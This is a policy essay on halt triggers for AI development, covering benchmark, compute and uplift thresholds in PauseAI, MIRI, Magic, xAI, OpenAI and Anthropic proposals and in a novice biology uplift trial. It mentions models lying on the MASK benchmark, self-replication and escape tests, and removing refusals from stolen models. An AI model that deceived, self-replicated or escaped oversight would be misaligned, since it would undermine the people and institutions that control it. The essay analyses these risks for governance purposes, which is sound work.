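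This does not fit well with how PauseAI describes its aim. The headline of the February 2025 text asks for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", and PauseAI Global (2026), in the movement's charter, asks for much the same. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development. A model scoring 86% was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now well behind it. An official who applied the cut-off would stop many more companies than the handful covered by the headline.

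PauseAI could reply that the limit isn't meant to rise with the frontier. If nobody knew in 2023 how to make a model beyond GPT-4 safe, the fact that companies have since built such models doesn't show that they are safe. But the proposal would then roll back what people may train, which is harder to win support for than a pause. *AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post, describes two less strict freezes, one that holds each company at its current level and one that lets the others catch up with the leader. It considers both worse than a limit based on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause.

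The Existential Risk Observatory, another campaign group, also started from GPT-4, but used it to set a limit on computation. The group noted that this limit would have to fall over time as better methods got more out of each FLOP. A limit on a benchmark score would not have to fall for that reason, because a model that improves through better methods will score higher. This is the best argument for naming a test, even if MMLU is the wrong test.

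PauseAI has since rewritten other parts of its proposal. PauseAI (2026) gives the agency a name, the AI Safety Agency, and lets a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. These countries could object to the instructions or values that developers give it. No benchmark could settle such a disagreement, so this part of the proposal relies openly on political judgement.

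### Magic's score starts the testing

Magic's policy attaches a much smaller consequence to a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming competitions. If a model exceeds that score, Magic must either have its tests for dangerous capabilities ready or halt development. When Magic wrote the policy in 2024, the best public models scored a little below 50%.

Magic starts testing a model for dangerous abilities when it can solve half of a set of programming puzzles. A model with that score may be better than anything available to the public, so this is a sensible time to test, even though the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The tests would cover hacking, automated AI research, autonomous replication and possibly biological weapons. METR's excerpts show that Magic described worrying levels of these abilities in words and called them illustrative.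 Magic will use these descriptions to help decide what to do about the results.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1, a model anyone can download, scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, already above the 50% cut-off. The comparison is rough because the maintainers of LiveCodeBench keep adding new problems so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. A score of 50% may therefore be harder to reach on one year's problems than on the next year's. A careful policy would state the dates of the problems as well as the score.

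Magic also set thresholds on private benchmarks. This protects the questions from leaking, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Magic compares its models with the best public models on these benchmarks, so the threshold rises as competitors improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by reviewers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, warns that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together.

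METR lists Magic among the eight of twelve companies that have a condition for halting development, but not among the seven that intend to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. That matters more for Magic than for a company with vaguer thresholds, because a model capable of scoring 55% can score only 48% if testers don't draw out its full capabilities, and the policy then requires no action.

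### xAI's numbers measure refusals and lies

Under the framework xAI published in August 2025, the company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The model must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it otherwise states.

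Neither number measures what the model can do. Suppose one model knows almost nothing about viruses but answers every question about them, while another could guide an expert through making a new virus but refuses 99 requests in 100. The first model fails xAI's test and the second passes. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to offer the model to customers, because the model would still refuse their requests. It makes less sense as protection against thieves, who could train the refusals out of a stolen model.

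SaferAI's reviewers distinguish key risk indicators, which measure how much danger there is, from key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. They want companies to pair the two, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a certain level of strength. By these definitions, the share of restricted queries that xAI's model answers is a control indicator. A ceiling of 1 in 20 may be needlessly strict for a weak model and much too loose for one that could help start a pandemic.

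The ceiling is also looser than it looks. If a model answers 1 restricted query in 20 and a user tries 20 different wordings, the chance of at least one answer is about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. They probably aren't. The chance could be lower, because a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the next, or higher, because a patient user learns which wordings work. The limit on lying is even looser, because a model that lies in 49 tests out of 100 would meet it.

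METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. xAI's framework is therefore not a halt trigger, even though it includes numbers. xAI also commits to those numbers only loosely, describing them as thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". SaferAI's reviewers found similar wording in most of the frameworks they read, often where the companies discuss pausing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the median overall score was 18%.

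Still, a number gives outsiders something to check. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but SaferAI's reviewers note that nobody knows exactly what would count as a violation. If a company promised that its model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and the model answered 1 in 10, that would probably count.

If xAI's model answered twice as many restricted queries as the ceiling allows, the company could not defend itself by disputing the meaning of a word like "severe", but it could still argue that "may" does not require it to act.

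### How long does a cut-off stay informative?

MMLU was hard when it was new. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 scored almost twice that in 2023. By early 2025 the best models were above 90%, which leaves little room to tell a very good model from a much better one, and errors in the questions leave even less.

Researchers responded with harder tests, but scores on these have also risen quickly. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert-level questions, in January 2025, no leading model reached 10%. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, came out that March, and public AI systems scored in the single digits. In February 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

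Benchmark scores can rise faster than diplomats can negotiate. PauseAI notes that treaties normally take years to make and wants a faster process for this reason. If negotiators had chosen a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 as a distant danger point in March 2025, a company would have passed it before they had agreed on much else. They would then have had to pick a new number, knowing which companies it would affect.

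Benchmark saturation is less of a problem once a halt trigger is in force, because the trigger only has to work once. If developers must stop at 86%, it doesn't matter that the benchmark can't distinguish models at 93% from models at 95%, because nobody is allowed to train them. Benchmarks saturate mainly because developers keep training more capable models. Rapid progress is therefore a stronger reason to adopt a cut-off quickly, or to choose the number last, than to avoid numbers altogether.

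A company that uses scores to decide on safeguards needs to keep replacing those scores. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with this by requiring measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the company has to define another. This keeps a warning level ahead of the model, but it also lets the company decide what that level is.

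A cut-off can also fail because nobody runs the test. RepliBench measures skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other machines, which is much closer to a real danger than anything in MMLU. But PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, which announces a website that tracks dangerous abilities, says that nobody had run RepliBench on new models for almost a year. A treaty that named RepliBench would need to pay someone to run it.

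### Is general knowledge a sign of danger?

PauseAI's cut-off is a score on a test of law, history and algebra, which reveals little about whether a model is dangerous. A model can know what an enzyme does and still be useless to someone working in a laboratory. PauseAI doesn't claim otherwise. Its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* names self-replication and the building of more powerful AI as red lines, and suggests measuring them with RepliBench and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill. PauseAI wants to press the "Pause Button" when evaluations show that we are "entering the danger zone", but it doesn't give a score on either test at which that zone begins.

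There is a decent reason to use a general-knowledge score as a trigger. Nobody knows what RepliBench score would mean that a model could escape, and PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory admit that they don't know exactly where the red lines for capabilities are, or always how to measure them. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to put the trigger well before the point of danger, where it is easier to set. A general-knowledge score can serve this purpose if models become broadly knowledgeable before they become dangerous. PauseAI wants development to stop before the dangerous abilities have fully matured, which fits this reasoning, although the proposal does not defend the 86% in these terms.

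METR uses the same idea as Magic in its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies that are still behind the leaders. While a company's models score below a general capability threshold, it can rely on low-cost tests. Once they pass the threshold, the company must test more thoroughly and adopt safeguards that depend on the particular dangers it finds.

The reply works much better for METR and Magic than for PauseAI, because their false alarms do much less harm. If a harmless model passes Magic's cut-off, the company spends some months writing tests that it will probably need anyway. If a harmless model passes PauseAI's cut-off, its developer must guarantee its safety or abandon it, and nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee. People who think the next model could kill everyone will accept many such false alarms, while people who think the danger is decades away will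 accept none, and an MMLU score can't settle their disagreement.

A general score can also miss a dangerous specialized model. A model trained almost entirely on code and reports of security flaws might attack networks well but score 60% on MMLU because its training included little law or history. PauseAI's conditions on size and computation would cover it only if it were very large, and its developer could argue that it is exempt as a narrow system.

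## Why do treaty drafts count computation, and what do they leave in words?

PauseAI's trigger would have required an agency to forecast the test score of a model that did not yet exist. Most people who draft AI treaties avoid this problem by limiting computation, which a developer has to plan and pay for before training begins. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. It shares most of its wording with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. The two texts differ in who can change the numbers and in how they word the parts that have no numbers.

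### The limits and who can move them

Both texts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. A developer may carry out a run between 10²² FLOP and these limits, but must first give an international body its code, access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without asking.

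In MIRI's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both give written approval for a run of this middle size. In the book's treaty, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

A country that discovers a run above the limit must report and stop it, and the run may resume only if the international body agrees. This rule is a level-four trigger, with a measure, a cut-off, an action and someone to decide. If the run has already finished, the treaty's governing council can demand extra monitoring, take away the hardware or call for sanctions.

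Both texts allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars if the body's director-general considers them safe. In the book's treaty, an exception needs approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In MIRI's agreement, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto an exception.

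The rules for changing the limits follow the same pattern. The director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The book's treaty requires a majority of the council members who vote, which could be as few as six. MIRI's agreement requires both the United States and China to consent. MIRI presents this as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes them hard to tighten. A fixed limit allows better models each year, so either country can in effect loosen it by vetoing every change.

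### Why they count operations

The drafters chose computation because nobody can forecast capability. Nobody knows how much training it would take to reach a dangerous level of capability, so they set a low limit on training computation. The limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. By then, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, many of which can be downloaded and can't be recalled, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

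Computation is also easier to police than an idea. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Both texts require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. A developer just within that limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters call all of these numbers guesses, but they still prefer numbers to phrases, partly because earlier arms-control treaties used numbers to prevent arguments over wording.

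A numerical threshold still needs a careful definition, because computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and lower precision is faster. Both texts count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats. An earlier draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading a huge training run would hardly count.

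### How fast must the limit fall?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators worry about and what they can measure. Computation is easy to measure, but its relationship to capability keeps changing. MIRI's drafters rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same estimate and gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

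Suppose countries adopt the 10²⁴ FLOP limit today and training efficiency triples every year. After three years, training will be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient, so countries must cut the limit to 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, to keep the same capability out of reach. If they leave the limit unchanged, a developer can obey it and still train a model as capable as one that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

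Threefold efficiency gains each year would weaken the other rules too. After a little over four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²², and anyone could train it without telling the international body. The limit on clusters would fail even sooner. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to train such a model today, but only 27 days after three years of these gains. The drafters expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the gains continued, and they do not want governments to monitor those machines.

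By this reckoning, the published limit is already too high. The drafters based it on the methods of mid-2025, and if efficiency has continued to triple every year, the same capability needed only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026. The drafters left some margin for this, but nobody knows how much.

The threefold rate is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Its experiments suggest that the gains depend heavily on the size of the run. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might have brought a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall only to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than that model's, so drafters should not count on the slower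 rate.

Progress is also uneven. The same research attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of computation, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like it would require immediately cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and an annual review would probably come too late. The director-general's 30-day emergency power would help only if someone noticed the invention.

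Officials who tried to measure the rate themselves could easily get it wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress partly by looking for new models that match older ones with less computation. It warns that a careless version of this method could extrapolate a fivefold saving in one month to a 244-million-fold (5¹²) gain in a year, a figure no council would use to set a limit.

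*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who thinks hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies less to limits that officials can revise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support computation thresholds as a first filter, have suggested revising them as often as every couple of months. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains, each revision would have to cut the limit by about 17%. The cut is easy to calculate, but under MIRI's rules the United States and China would have to agree to it six times a year.

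### What the words have to do

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to slow this erosion by banning the research that causes it. The ban uses no numbers. It forbids countries to permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, as the rest of the agreement describes them, and defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether a model meets that definition, and a model that did would already be too dangerous to have.

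Nobody can apply the definition of superintelligence, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model above the computation limits without permission is trying to build it. A company that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model without first obtaining an exception can't defend itself by pointing out that weather models are harmless. Countries may respond to a project aimed at superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

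Drafters have no number to use for research, so MIRI's agreement relies on words. It restricts better training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to reach it. Suppose a researcher publishes a technique that cuts the computation needed for training by 10%. If ten other researchers each publish a similar technique in the same year, and the savings combine, the computation needed falls by a factor of about three. Together, the techniques account for a whole year's erosion of the computation limit, even though none of them is dramatic on its own.

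The drafters surely mean to stop this, since they list the steady "grind" of such improvements first among the dangers of continued research. An official could argue that the eleven papers together "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but would still have to decide which authors broke the rule.

The book's treaty omits the adverbs. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities "or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", so it covers all eleven papers. It also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning, and arguably covers an engineer who makes an existing chatbot use less electricity. This wording leaves less to interpret, but it restricts far more people who pose no danger.

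MIRI's narrower version explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" toward superintelligence. But a better method for training a model to read X-rays might also work for training models on other tasks.

Both texts create a research division that decides which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring, so an official's interpretation prevails over the developer's. The division can also propose changes to the boundary. For runs above 10²² FLOP, MIRI's agreement adds a list of approved techniques. An inspector can compare a developer's code with the list without deciding whether an improvement is "significant". But the list constrains only the runs that inspectors know about, and every useful new technique leads to another argument about whether to add it.

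A second halt trigger applies below 10²⁴ FLOP and is defined entirely in words. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the international body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The quoted phrase is at level one. This trigger becomes the main protection once the numerical limit is too high, because the dangerous model would then appear among the permitted runs.

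The body can also test models from these permitted runs and use the results to adjust the limits. The drafters rejected capability as the basis for the limit, but they need capability tests to keep it at the right level. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow roughly the same capability for decades if the research ban worked perfectly, but it would be 27 times too high after three years if the ban failed completely, even if all computation was counted correctly.

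### Gains from computation after the main training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of how computation can rank models wrongly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was weaker on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the estimate is correct, a limit set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. This is a bigger problem for limits near the frontier than for MIRI's, which would have banned both.

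Fine-tuning, a form of post-training that adjusts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that specify figures, only MIRI's includes a separate ban on large post-training runs. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP is 1% of 10²⁵, so a developer could fine-tune most existing models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without breaking it, though inspectors would have to approve any work that took more than 10²² FLOP.

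A model can also improve without further training if its user lets it reason for longer, or has it attempt a problem a hundred times and keeps the best answer. The computation this takes is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules based on training computation and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

MIRI's limits also leave out inference. The commentary says that the research ban must cover better algorithms for inference, but the agreement's own list of restricted research covers only training methods and chips. A technique that made old models reason much better would fall under the treaty only if an official decided that it "materially" advanced toward superintelligence.

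The drafters argue that countries should stop early, before any model is dangerous simply to run. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence very much. That view is harder to defend now that Anthropic rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research. If running existing models can produce better methods, a ban on large training runs leaves one source of progress unrestricted. The drafters accept that controlling inference would require more invasive monitoring, and that it gets harder the longer countries wait.

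*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a different measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. If the weights were equal, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would score the same if it used ten times as much for inference. This measure would probably track capability better, as the paper argues, though it calls the measure imperfect. But it is much less useful for a halt, because nobody knows before training how long people will later run the model on a task, so a regulator would have to guess, as under PauseAI's proposal.

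### Drafts that rely more on judgement

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty sets a Moratorium Threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers must follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The moratorium is stricter than MIRI's ban because countries must prohibit the possession and use of larger models as well as their development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4.

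The treaty describes both thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and requires countries to meet at least once a year to review the moratorium. If efficiency triples every year, they would have to cut the thresholds by two-thirds at each annual meeting to keep the same models out of reach. People may also disagree about where to set the initial threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a proposal under Miotti's own name that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same rate, the gap between the two figures equals more than six years of progress.

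Miotti would also require countries to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", however little computation their training takes. This is a sensible precaution against efficient models that stay under the moratorium's computation limit. But human-level AI means human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a critic could argue that today's chatbots already qualify. One government could therefore accuse another of breaking the treaty even if every training run was under the limit.

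Other drafters rely almost entirely on words. Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that sets two thresholds, a "tolerable" and an "unacceptable" level of risk. Only a joint international laboratory may develop a model above the first, and nobody may develop one above the second until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. New algorithms won't make these thresholds outdated, but people have to agree on how risky a model is before they can apply them.

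Scholefield and colleagues use computation only as a first filter. Once a model exceeds their threshold, auditors examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. A network of government AI safety institutes can then pause development if the risks are "unacceptable". The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, says these risks include loss of control.

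As with Magic's benchmark score, a threshold that is too low does little damage here, because it only leads to an unnecessary audit. A threshold that is too high is still a problem, because nobody audits an efficient model that stays below it. (The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold works in a similar way, although the duties above it are lighter.)

But the decision to stop depends on the institutes' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues' own review gives reasons to doubt that this judgement would be reliable. Small changes to a test's wording can change its results significantly. The UK's institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, cited in the review, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The institutes may often face a model that has passed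 several alarming tests, with no agreement on what the results mean.

The conditional treaty would also need the institutes to trust each other, because an institute in one country would have to accept another's finding that a model is too dangerous, sometimes without access to the model. The Observatory wants both the United States and China in the treaty, but when Scholefield and colleagues wrote their review, China had no official AI safety institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. MIRI's agreement avoids this difficulty by giving American and Chinese inspectors equal power to refuse a run.

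## Can "meaningful assistance" with a weapon be measured?

Companies that test their models for dangerous abilities have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, unlike treaty drafters who limit computation. Most of these companies define the limit with an adjective or an adverb. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, set a threshold for models that can "meaningfully assist" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy uses "significantly help" instead. In the company policies that METR collected, Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift", and Meta to a group that can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a new biological agent.

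The closest wording to "meaningful assistance" from outside the companies is "substantially increase", in the Beijing statement. But company language could easily end up in a treaty, since Segerie wants negotiators to start from the thresholds that companies have already written.

Two companies describe an outcome instead of a degree of help. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, describes a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. Magic describes a non-expert who, with the model's help, "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent". An outcome is easier to check than a degree of help, but neither company specifies how often the person has to succeed, so "can" could mean that one person in ten succeeds or one in a million.

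### Four companies' wordings

The table splits four companies' wordings into the parts a tester would need. The first Anthropic row is from the 2025 policy, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced in February. The second is based on a later version of the policy, as described in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms. The Google DeepMind wording dates from September 2025.

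| Threshold | Whose ability? | Compared with what? | To do what? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" them |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Significantly" |
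| Anthropic, version 3.3 | Not stated | World-leading specialists | Develop new biological or chemical weapons from start to finish | Enough to stand in for the specialists |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out certain reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, "high" risk | People with a PhD, or with a science education | Not stated | Develop and deliver a new threat (PhD) or a known one (science education) | "Meaningful uplift" |

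No row has a number in the last column. Microsoft's other risk levels don't help much, because a model that gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat is only a medium risk, and somebody has to decide when "some" becomes "meaningful".

Anthropic's newer version replaces the adverb with a comparison to specialists. According to ConductAtlas, the previous wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But the change seems to raise the threshold, because a model could help such a team substantially without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

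Google DeepMind's wording is closest to what people fear but also the hardest to test. Expected harm depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how many would die if one of them succeeded, and no test of a model can measure either number. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, describes the revision as an improvement but says the company still relies on internal judgment.

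### OpenAI's sentence

OpenAI's wording is the most complete of the five, since only the amount is missing. It defines the "High" level of biological and chemical capability in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI does not have to stop developing a model that reaches this level, but it must tighten its security and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model reaches that level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A campaign that used the novice sentence as a halt trigger would therefore attach a much heavier consequence to it than OpenAI does.

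The "Critical" wording is also harder to test. Testers can't ask experts to design a new pathogen to see whether a model helps them, but they could let a model run laboratory equipment on a harmless substitute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, so both sentences may change.

OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That plausibly covers both a first-year biology student and a graduate who has spent a summer in a laboratory, and their chances of success would differ a lot. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that it isn't clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100%. If 100,000 novices tried, a 0.01% success rate would give ten people a weapon, which most readers would consider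 intolerable. But at that rate, a trial with 100 aided participants would have only a 1% chance of recording a success.

"Counterfactual" means counting only what a model adds to what the novice could have done anyway. OpenAI measures that addition against the tools of 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. Fixing the year keeps small gains from going unnoticed as they add up. If each of five successive models made success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the fifth model would make success 3.7 times as likely as the 2021 tools did.

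The drawback of using the tools of 2021 as the baseline is that a model can cross the line while adding nothing to what a rival's free model already offers. Such a model still counts as over the line, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

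"Known biological or chemical threats" also covers a wide range, from a poison that could kill a family to a disease that could kill millions. OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm that might narrow the range. In the 2025 framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The novice sentence is the same in both documents. An official who used these definitions to decide which threats count would get a very different list from each.

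The remaining term is "meaningful". OpenAI describes its 2026 tiers as a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but for biology it lists examples instead of quantities. A model in the middle tier, which now contains the sentence about novices, gives advice similar to an expert's and allows "accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model in the bottom tier already "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting". Two careful readers could easily place the same model in different tiers. The examples also describe the quality of the advice, while the threshold depends on what people manage to do with it.

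### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures what people manage to do with and without a model. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. The researchers should publish their definition of success in advance, and the people who judge the work shouldn't know who had the model.

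*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is probably the closest anyone can get to the tools of 2021.

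Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that represented steps in making a virus. Three of these formed the core sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, so the models appear to have slightly lowered the completion rate, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

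Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people had finished, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all.

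The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have many to choose from. But Hong and colleagues tried several other models and got similar pooled results. The estimate also doesn't measure what OpenAI's threshold describes, which is a novice creating a threat. That requires finishing the sequence, and someone who gets further before failing has not finished it. But a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twenty.

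### Would this result stop anything?

Suppose a treaty halted training whenever a trial like this one showed that a model raised novices' success, and negotiators were choosing between cut-offs of any increase, 1.5 times and 2 times. The planned comparison gives 0.79, which is below all three. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is above only the first. But both intervals contain 1, 1.5 and 2, so, based on this trial, the true effect could be above or below any of the cut-offs.

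The text therefore needs a rule about who must prove what. Here, that rule decides whether training stops, and choosing between cut-offs of 1.5 and 2 makes no difference. If the regulator has to show that the effect is above the cut-off, training stops only if the whole interval lies above it, so in this case training continues under all three cut-offs. If the developer has to show that the effect is below the cut-off, training continues only if the whole interval lies below it, so in this case training stops under all three.

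With a cut-off of 3, however, training could continue regardless of who had the burden of proof, because both intervals end at 2.62. A noisy trial can be useful in this way, although many people would not accept a model that makes novices two and a half times as likely to succeed.

The negotiators could also specify how likely an increase must be before training has to stop. If the uncertainty around 1.42 is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 1.5 and about a 13% chance that it is above 2. Training would therefore stop under a rule that required a 10% chance of a doubling, but not under one that required a 20% chance.

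Whoever sets the cut-off would still have to decide whether to use a ratio. Doubling a success rate of 5% gives five more successes for every 100 people who try, while doubling a rate of one in a million gives one more for every million. A cut-off based on the difference between the old and new rates would distinguish these cases, but one based on the ratio would not.

### Who should have to prove it?

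The Beijing signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and OpenAI has moved some way towards this. The company writes in its 2026 framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It did the same for hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its newest model.

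This is a sensible precaution, but hardly any model could pass a strict version of it in a trial this size. Suppose a model is no help at all, and five people in each group finish the core sequence. The ratio is about 1, but the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.3, so the developer couldn't rule out a doubling or even a tripling.

If the regulator has the burden of proof instead, dangerous models can pass the test. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of finishing, so it would miss such a model nearly two times in three.

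The trial was this weak because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the unaided group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the actual unaided rate of 6.6%, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. On the same timetable, that would take more than 100,000 hours of laboratory work. If a model did double the rate, the larger trial would probably show that it helps, but not that it helps by at least a factor of two.

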